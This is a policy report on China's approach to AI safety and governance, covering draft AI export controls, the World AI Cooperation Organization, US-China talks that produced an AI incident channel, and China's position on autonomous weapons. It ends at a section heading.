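*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that the registrations became public on 22 October through a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. GLM-5.3 was still available to download that day. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes advance registration as a requirement for certain exports while the final catalogue is pending.

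Chinese companies can still publish their models, but they can no longer decide alone whether to release the most advanced ones. The officials who register these releases can also refuse or delay them. Beijing had no such checkpoint when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Tsinghua CISS calls the largest open-weight model so far.

The draft reflects a desire both to prevent misuse and to keep valuable technology in China. Banning exports of malicious-code technology makes sense as protection against misuse. But the controls also cover chip design and target top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A high rank shows that a model is valuable, but a valuable model isn't necessarily dangerous. The exemption for online services fits both motives, because a company can monitor its users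 and cut them off while keeping its technology at home. The draft does not limit what companies build or use inside China.

### Are company heads less worried than scientists?

Chinese AI company leaders say less about danger than Yao and Zeng do. No head of a leading Chinese laboratory has made such warnings a regular theme, and Xu's advice to speed up is close to the opposite. Graylin found that laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter and already thought the existing rules burdensome.

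Commercial pressure is one reason to discount what Chinese AI company leaders say about safety. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's count, and companies there charge very little for text services. Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on testing. But American executives face intense competition too, and some talk about human extinction. The difference may be that an American executive who warns of catastrophe can influence legislation in Washington, while a Chinese executive has less say in public debate and would draw a regulator's attention to his own product.

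The state also shapes what the companies work on. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Companies have learned to supply what the mandatory tests mainly require, proof that a model avoids banned content. In an interview that ChinAI cites, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said the rules don't require regular adversarial testing of frontier models and mainly rely on researchers to act ethically and report promptly to the government. If officials demanded tests for loss of control, some of the companies' apparent indifference might disappear quickly. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, which gives companies a reason to prepare.

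The contrast between executives and scientists also has exceptions. Gao Wen, a scientist, sounds much like the executives, while Tang Jie, a company leader, sounds more like the worried scientists.

In 2026, Chinese AI companies did some safety work that no rule required. Tencent published outside evaluations, and DeepSeek commissioned a test of whether its model could escape control. They may have been anticipating new rules or reassuring foreign customers, and they may also have been worried. If a company delayed a profitable release because of its own loss-of-control test, without a government order, that would show that it was worried. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the closest case, but the reviews Zhipu described were about security, and it published the weights within weeks.

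## What kind of international AI governance does China ask for?

China asks for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with an equal say for every state and help for poorer ones to build and use AI. Since 2023 it has put forward a governance initiative, a UN resolution, an action plan and a new international organisation. As far as their published terms show, none of these obliges a company or a government to test, disclose or stop anything. Some Chinese experts have gone much further and proposed that states jointly suspend dangerous AI research in an emergency. A conference body that the Cyberspace Administration of China organises published their plan in November 2025.

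### Four texts and few duties

China's strongest early statement came in July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", in a speech that MIRI quotes. China has not specified in its official proposals since then who would make that decision.

That October, the foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. It said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep others from doing so. The ministry also supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" about creating a body to govern AI. This commits China to taking part in talks, but the ministry did not say what powers the body should have.

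Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that many AI risks are international and best handled through cooperation. Britain had chosen which countries to invite to the Bletchley summit, so China's objection to exclusive groups seems to depend partly on whether China is invited. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the ministerial statement, in which governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. It did sign the much broader statement in Paris in February 2025.

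In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. The resolution is only a recommendation, so it does not require rich countries to pay for this help. The UN secretary-general later sent the Assembly a report on funding options, described in its title as "voluntary".

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has the most on safety of the four. Its 13 proposals include risk assessments, emergency response, a global system for sharing information about threats, and shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept. China also proposed a compliance system for open-source AI but did not specify what developers would have to comply with. Concordia AI read the plan as strong support for international safety measures but doubted its practical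 effect. China issued it in the name of the World AI Conference, and Concordia AI could find no government body responsible for carrying it out.

The UN General Assembly has set up two things the plan asked for, an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. UN members had already agreed on both in 2024, so China was backing existing proposals as well as making its own.

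### WAICO, from proposal to launch

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation to promote joint innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

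Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

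Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. They bring the total to at least 37. No major Western democracy was among the founders. Without the United States, WAICO cannot set limits on frontier AI that apply to most leading developers.

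Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement refers to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the telecommunications body of the former Soviet states, lists the promotion of safe and ethical AI after wider access to the technology. The ministry's summary does not mention any power to test models, inspect laboratories or penalise members. It also omits who will pay for WAICO, how members will vote and when the agreement takes effect. The day after the signing, the ministry promised to get WAICO running as soon as possible, according to a headline on the business news site 每经网.

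Xi made the clearest offer of help in his speech to the conference, where he promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, along with AI cooperation centres for South-East Asia and Africa. The training programme is small. More than 130 countries belong to the main UN group of developing states, so an even split would give each fewer than eight places a year.

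### What the proposals share and what they omit

In every proposal, China asks for the UN to be the main venue, equality between states, a right to develop AI, and aid for poorer countries, and it opposes blocs and technology denial. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should be a "symphony" rather than one country's "solo performance". According to CGTN (2026), China officially presents the organisation WAICO as a response to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

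These principles also suit China. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, and most of them want more access to AI rather than limits on it. American export controls are the main case of technology denial, and they affect China most, since few poorer countries have companies that could train a frontier model even if they could buy the chips.

China has not always followed the principles it promotes. Its draft export controls of October 2026 would deny some AI technology to foreigners. Beijing could defend them as ordinary security policy, but Washington defends its own controls the same way, so the dispute is partly over which restrictions are legitimate.

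China's official proposals do not include a cap on AI capabilities, inspections of laboratories, or penalties for governments or companies that break the rules. The nearest thing to a limit is the demand that AI always remain under human control, which would be hard to apply because nobody has defined how much control is enough or who would check. China accepted a firmer limit on one use of AI in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

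### The World Internet Conference plan

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) sets out in detail what China's official proposals leave vague. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and people from Zeng's institutes made up much of the writing group. The contributors included people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the AI company MiniMax and several foreign universities. Some may only have commented on a draft, so a company's name on the list does not commit it to anything.

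The experts warned that AI could threaten strategic security and "even human survival". They looked for remedies in existing international bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the World Health Organization (WHO).

| What the experts proposed | Where they took the idea from | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and testing of frontier models, with reports across borders | IAEA checks and the duty to report nuclear accidents | Who runs the tests, and which models they cover |
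| Public reviews of whether states keep their commitments | World Trade Organization reviews of trade policy | Any penalty beyond a damaged reputation |
| Emergency powers to suspend hazardous research, halt the use of a model and freeze funds | The WHO's emergency committee | Who declares an emergency, and what happens if a state refuses |
| International rules for computing power, chips, data and algorithms | Trade, aviation and shipping bodies | Whether the rules would limit computing power or only share it more fairly |
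| Heavier duties for the leaders in AI | The UN climate convention | Whether China would count as a leader or as a developing country |

The last gap could matter a great deal. Under the climate convention China counts as a developing country, which spared it the binding emissions cuts that rich countries accepted in the 1990s. But China is one of the two leading powers in AI, and a system that put the heaviest duties on the leaders would do little for safety if it exempted one of them.

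The experts want the UN to run all this through a platform mandated by the General Assembly, and they suggest that international conventions could gradually make its rules binding. They admit that negotiating conventions usually takes years, while AI changes every month. They propose updating standards regularly, which would help with technical details but would not help governments agree any faster on who may order a laboratory to stop.

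The plan includes the usual Chinese complaints about export controls and "small cliques", but it would also let states restrict the spread of technology in an emergency. These positions are compatible if the experts object mainly to a few governments making such decisions for everyone else.

The Chinese government has not adopted the plan. AI Safety in China said the plan could influence the CAC, because the CAC organises the conference, but noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. The plan is good evidence that Chinese institutions will put their names to a discussion of internationally ordered halts to AI research, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept such a halt in a Chinese laboratory.

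### A treaty, a pause or an agency?

Officials have been most open to an international agency, since the 2023 initiative already mentioned one. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, several people raised with Alvin Graylin, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for AI safety tests, modelled on the IAEA and perhaps linked to the UN. Graylin and colleagues describe this as the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he came across. His contacts also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A common testing standard is a much smaller step than an agency with inspectors, because each country could still do its own testing.

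Officials have been vaguer about a binding treaty. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" for AI under the UN. Robust rules need not be legally binding, and he did not mention a treaty in the passage that MIRI quotes.

In *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约？* (2025), Shen Wei and Wu Bingxuan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, is a poor model because of its form, its drafting and the limited number of countries taking part. They don't oppose binding treaties in general, and want China to help write binding rules while it continues to develop non-binding ones. However, the convention they criticize covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not loss of control.

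Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has complained that existing AI agreements consist mostly of non-binding principles, according to AI Safety in China. Her concern is biological weapons, and she points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system and that no specialised treaty covers the dangers AI adds. She wants stronger cooperation through the UN, but great-power rivalry, which she names as an obstacle, would also hinder negotiations there.

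Some prominent Chinese experts have put their names to a different approach. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed that only a small group of leading countries and companies discuss the most advanced AI, while a wider group has a separate track on using AI in the public interest. The memo's 30 authors include Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Not every author agreed with every recommendation, according to the memo, but the three were willing to join a proposal at odds with the official preference for all states having an equal say.

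The argument for a small group is that only a few countries have companies that can build frontier models, and they could agree on tests faster than 193 governments could. The objection is that all other countries would live with the risks but have no vote. The World Internet Conference plan deals with this by having experts handle routine risks and refer the gravest ones to national leaders, all within the UN.

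Chinese scientists have also backed firm limits in unofficial statements. Scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines on AI behaviour that countries could verify. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council the power to pause dangerous AI under strict conditions. His proposal would apply only in China, but a government without that power at home would struggle to carry out an international agreement to pause.

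MIRI's collection, updated in October 2026, contains no statement by a Chinese official supporting a pause in AI development or a treaty against superintelligence, though MIRI would have had every reason to include one. It also contains no official reply to the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Officials may have replied elsewhere, and even if they did not, their silence would not mean they refused. The state press's hostile coverage of Dario Amodei's proposal in September 2026 is weak evidence of the official position, because the proposal also called for tighter chip controls.

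### Who gains from Chinese leadership?

Critics, whose view Graylin describes before giving his own, see WAICO as China's attempt to get its standards in place, and make other countries dependent on its technology, before the UN agrees on anything binding. A government whose officials train in China, on Chinese models, might well adopt Chinese safety tests. If enough governments did so, those tests could become the default in international standards bodies. Adopting the tests would probably also mean adopting some of China's rules on political content.

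Some Chinese writers openly seek such influence. Zhou argues that China needs a comprehensive AI law partly to gain a greater say in global rules. Other accusations are weaker. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, about five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the proposal cannot have been a response to it, though rivalry may have sped up WAICO's launch.

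Poorer countries have their own reasons to join. The World Internet Conference experts cite a UN count showing that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries had taken part in all of them. They also report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and that, relative to income, specialised AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich countries. A government in that position may care little whether help comes from China or the United States.

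Demand for help also exists independently of China. Before the UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments mostly put capacity-building first, while most non-government groups put safety first. Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for AI skills, data and computing power. At the WAICO launch, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

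The membership supports both views. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba had political reasons to join a Chinese-led body, but Vietnam signed despite its territorial disputes with China. Signing also required little of members, since no duties or fees have been announced and they can still work with American companies.

Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's programme closely matches what the UN wants to do for developing countries. He therefore thinks outside governments should take part as observers and help write the standards. That would give them some influence over the tests, but it would also give WAICO more authority. WAICO's first technical guidelines should make it easier for governments to decide whether to take part. If a government could meet them with American or European models and tests, the fear of dependence on China would look exaggerated.

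## What has China wanted from AI talks with the United States?

By American accounts, China went to its first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to complain about chip controls. In September 2026 it agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, although the United States had kept those controls off the agenda. By then, American models had become good enough at hacking to worry both governments. China still wants freer access to technology and recognition as an equal, but it now has reason to want a prompt warning when an American model goes wrong. It does not appear to have proposed limits on what either country may build.

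### Geneva and the nuclear promise

Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, recalls that Chinese officials at first gave discussing AI safety a "cold shoulder". In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he says they disliked discussing it while competition in AI was intensifying and Washington was restricting exports. He says they became willing to talk after realising that other countries expected the two leading powers to show leadership, and that talking had little downside. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks when they met in California in November 2023.

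Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the same council, says instead in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has long sought such a dialogue. Both accounts could be true if Chinese officials were reluctant at first and became keen once they saw a use for the talks.

McGuire thinks China wanted to use the talks to get chips. The American delegation in Geneva brought technical experts, who described the greatest risks the two countries shared, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account and says the two sides had expected different conversations.

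Both writers are American, and McGuire worked for the government that China was complaining about. Beijing had also listed six participating bodies, so its delegation was probably not all diplomats. Beijing's choice of delegates may partly reflect habit, since the foreign ministry leads China's AI diplomacy and its officials know more about export controls than about testing models.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Concordia AI newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes the agreement to the Geneva talks, which Singer considers a failure.

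The statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still be used in the systems that detect an attack and advise a leader, where an error could also start a war. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications would be unrealistic. China also gave up little by making the promise, because no leader wants to hand the final decision to a machine. McGuire calls the statement a sensible step but a poor model for harder agreements. He believes the two governments would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability.

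### Mythos ends a two-year gap

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, and both were responsible. According to Gewirtz, Vice President JD Vance and other senior Trump administration officials openly mocked AI safety, so the United States did not want talks either. These officials began to take AI safety more seriously in spring 2026, when Anthropic briefed them on Mythos, a model it had released only to a limited group. Singer notes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

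Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or a pretext for denying China access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's forum on the May summit. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from Chinese users and leave China's telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Matt Sheehan, speaking to ChinaTalk alongside Gewirtz, said some people who dealt with the Chinese bureaucracy reported that officials saw Mythos as one more cyber problem they could handle, while others reported that officials were shaken.

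If Lee is right, Mythos gave China a reason to talk that did not depend on chips, because a country that cannot use the best defensive tools gains more from early warning of an attack. In the same forum, Paul Triolo wanted Washington to consider whether China could also use such models for defense. China would benefit greatly from that, but neither government appears to have proposed it.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed with Xi to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue without naming any topics. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken beforehand of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal gangs. He said they might start within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to start.

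Bessent's aim may have mattered less to Beijing than to Washington. Sheehan suggested that Chinese leaders worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists because they are mainly worried about the United States. Gewirtz disagreed and said he knew of no regime more inclined to plan for the worst. He thought Chinese officials had assumed that AI added little to existing chemical and biological threats. If so, convincing test results could change their minds, though on Sheehan's view they would still care more about what the American government might do with the same models.

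### What Chinese experts hoped for and feared

Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua's security research centre, called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and asked for narrow cooperation instead. Her proposals included technical exchanges on safety testing, joint rehearsals for an AI emergency, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that the last of these is urgent because a government in a crisis may be unable to tell a malfunctioning system from a deliberate attack. She asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI, but makes no comparable request of Beijing.

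According to Concordia AI, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also feared that governments would use AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and the movement of researchers. This fear has some basis, because a rule against spreading powerful models would hurt Chinese companies that publish theirs much more than American companies that sell access to closed ones.

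Sun wanted to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and agreeing more detailed rules. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Cai, by contrast, shared the official view that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. China may want both equal standing with Washington and the support of the countries that such a club would exclude.

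State media were also inconsistent. Just before the May summit, the *People's Daily* described AI safety risks as a challenge the two countries shared, like climate change. A later state media commentary expressed Cai's fear more harshly. It claimed that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing shortly before the September summit.

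### An incident channel, without chips

Four days before the first round, Bessent told Axios that he wanted to discuss shared risks and avoid "bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the talks to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). China's foreign ministry had responded that week to American companies' calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering".

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September, alongside the two countries' trade negotiations. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.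 Stanciuc adds that Beijing has wanted to reopen this subject more consistently than any other.

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted one sentence to AI and did not mention the proposal. On 24 September, the commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trade officials had thus replaced the diplomats who went to Geneva. The same officials negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so they could easily link AI to those subjects even if it is a separate agenda item.

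Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue no later than November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence, including in its announcement of the deal, *Urgent* (2026).

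Wang Yi gave Chinese reporters a longer account, which Xinhua carried in *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to jointly prevent its misuse. He also said that each country should use its own strengths rather than guard against the other (各展所长而不是相互设防). Wang did not mention chips in that passage, but export controls are the most obvious way the United States guards against China.

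玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gave the clearest description of China's aims for the November round in its early October post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November, which ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

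| Subject | Bessent's aims | Chinese aims, according to 玉渊谭天 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release | Agree on categories and grades of risk, including what counts as serious loss of control |
| Incidents | Set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents | Settle what to report, how soon and in how much detail, and what happens if a government fails to report |
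| Participation | Prevent misunderstanding between the two countries' systems | Give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard |

The Chinese list is the more demanding of the two on incidents. Bessent had presented the channel as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty, but the Chinese post said that it could not remain a verbal promise. Statements by unnamed negotiators do not commit Beijing to anything, and governments find it easier to demand reports than to send them. Still, the incidents the post wanted reported were models escaping or going out of control, so the Chinese side was thinking about accidents as well as hostile hacking.

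By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) pointed out that even a well-run channel would help only after something had gone wrong. He wanted the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

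### How much do chips still matter?

China accepted a channel for AI talks with the United States without getting any concession on chips. This counts against the idea that it sees such talks only as a way to get chip concessions, although China gave up little by accepting the channel, which came with an extended trade truce.

Chinese authorities have also held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the Trump administration had approved for sale. In November, Bessent said there had been few orders. Lee explains that China's AI companies want the computing power, while security officials fear becoming dependent on American chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment may therefore matter more to Beijing than controls on chips, since the equipment would help China make its own.

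Washington has used chips to apply pressure rather than trading them for safety. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including those on computing power that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groups but said Beijing and Washington were still in contact about the summit, according to 中国新闻网's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

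### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would require a person to take part whenever AI chose a target, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave the individual targets to machines.

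The Chinese summary mentions neither rule. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something the leaders agreed, and does not refer to military use. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

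Bessent may have read a military promise into Xi's general formula, since control over all AI would include control over weapons. Or the leaders may have discussed the matter and Beijing chose not to publish it, perhaps because the PLA had not approved any wording. Both governments had announced the incident channel in September, so the lack of a Chinese announcement this time is a reason for caution. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. If Beijing confirmed even the narrower version, it would have gone well beyond the nuclear statement, and McGuire would have been wrong to think nuclear weapons were the only case.

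It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Abiri's article of 24 November still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have reported a meeting by early December. Officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

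### Which topics stand a chance?

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for the dialogue on a scale of 1 to 5, first for the chance that official talks would make progress on them and then for the topics' importance in reducing serious risks. The groups were seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety.

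Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The six safety experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The topics that ranked highest on importance and feasibility combined were AI's potential to help people build chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

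Kimmel's panel was a very small sample of thirteen people whom he knew or whom others referred to him. It included no Chinese officials, so its ratings of feasibility are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on that month was not among the panel's leading topics, which suggests that governments can agree more easily on how to contact each other than on what to discuss.

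An agreed channel can still fail in a crisis. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the PLA did not connect the call. In 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Kimmel fears that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way. A rule like the one 玉渊谭天 described, with deadlines and consequences for not reporting, would partly address this problem if China agreed to follow it.

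### Would Beijing bargain in good faith?

McGuire argues that Chinese leaders will refuse any limit that slows China down, because they worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He says they use safety talks to seek technology, and he thinks they did so in Geneva. He also cites China's poor record on arms control and says that nobody could verify an AI agreement.

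McGuire therefore proposes "maximum pressure". Writing shortly before the May summit, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI and would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. Tighter export controls, he argued, could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises because a stronger United States could detect and punish cheating. In the meantime, he would still hold a narrow dialogue to build relationships.

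Singer agrees with much of this and rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. But he thinks China has changed since 2024, and points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results Jack Clark of Anthropic described as similar to his own company's. Singer wants the two governments to compare methods of testing models while holding back anything that would reveal sensitive data or help people misuse biology.

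Sheehan argues that the United States could benefit from such talks without trusting Beijing. Chinese companies test far less for extreme risks than American ones do, and criminals could misuse a Chinese model against anyone, so the United States would gain from better Chinese testing even if Chinese officials cared only about their own security. But Sheehan acknowledges that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it.

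Kimmel accepts several of the hawks' complaints, including that China has weakly enforced earlier cyber and trade commitments. He adds that both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing. He sees this as a reason to choose topics where their interests overlap, not to give up. He would leave export controls to the economic talks, but that separation may be hard to maintain because the September round on AI was part of those talks.

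McGuire's plan depends on China negotiating once it is far behind, as he expects it to. But Kimmel notes that in nuclear weapons, China appears to be racing for parity instead of accepting controls from a weaker position. If Chinese leaders treat AI the same way, maximum pressure would make them spend more on catching up and leave them less willing to discuss limits.

The 2026 talks have not settled whether China would accept mutual limits on AI development, because Washington has not offered them. It has proposed only alerts and exchanges about testing, which China could accept without slowing down. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

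## Where does China stand on autonomous weapons and military AI?

China has said since 2018 that it wants a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the United States and Russia oppose such a treaty. But Chinese diplomats define these weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not cover any weapon that an army has or wants. They also say that treaty negotiations should wait until "the conditions are mature", and China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 to press for faster progress. Chinese military writers worry far more about falling behind the United States than about what the weapons might do.

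### From a protocol to a ban on use

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols restricting landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

In December 2016, China took a position close to that of campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) questions whether such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. It also states that they cannot judge proportionality, or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. China feared that cheap autonomous weapons would make wars "easier and more frequent", and it supported a binding protocol on their use, similar to the one on blinding lasers. It argued that each country's own legal review of its new weapons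 was not enough, because these reviews vary from state to state and bind nobody.

In the same 2016 paper, China insisted that states first agree on a definition, as it has ever since. It dismissed both "human judgement", a phrase used in Pentagon policy, and "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, as too vague. In later papers it has asked only for "human control", so Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) is too generous in describing meaningful human control as China's consistent position.

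On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed China among 26 states that supported a ban. When the campaigners asked for details, China told them that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

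A ban on use alone would still let an army build, test and store the weapons, leaving it able to use them once a war began. China's approach has a precedent in the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans their use and transfer but not their development. The gap is more serious for AI because a blinding laser is a separate device, whereas an army could make a supervised drone fully autonomous with new software.

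### A drone that falls outside the ban

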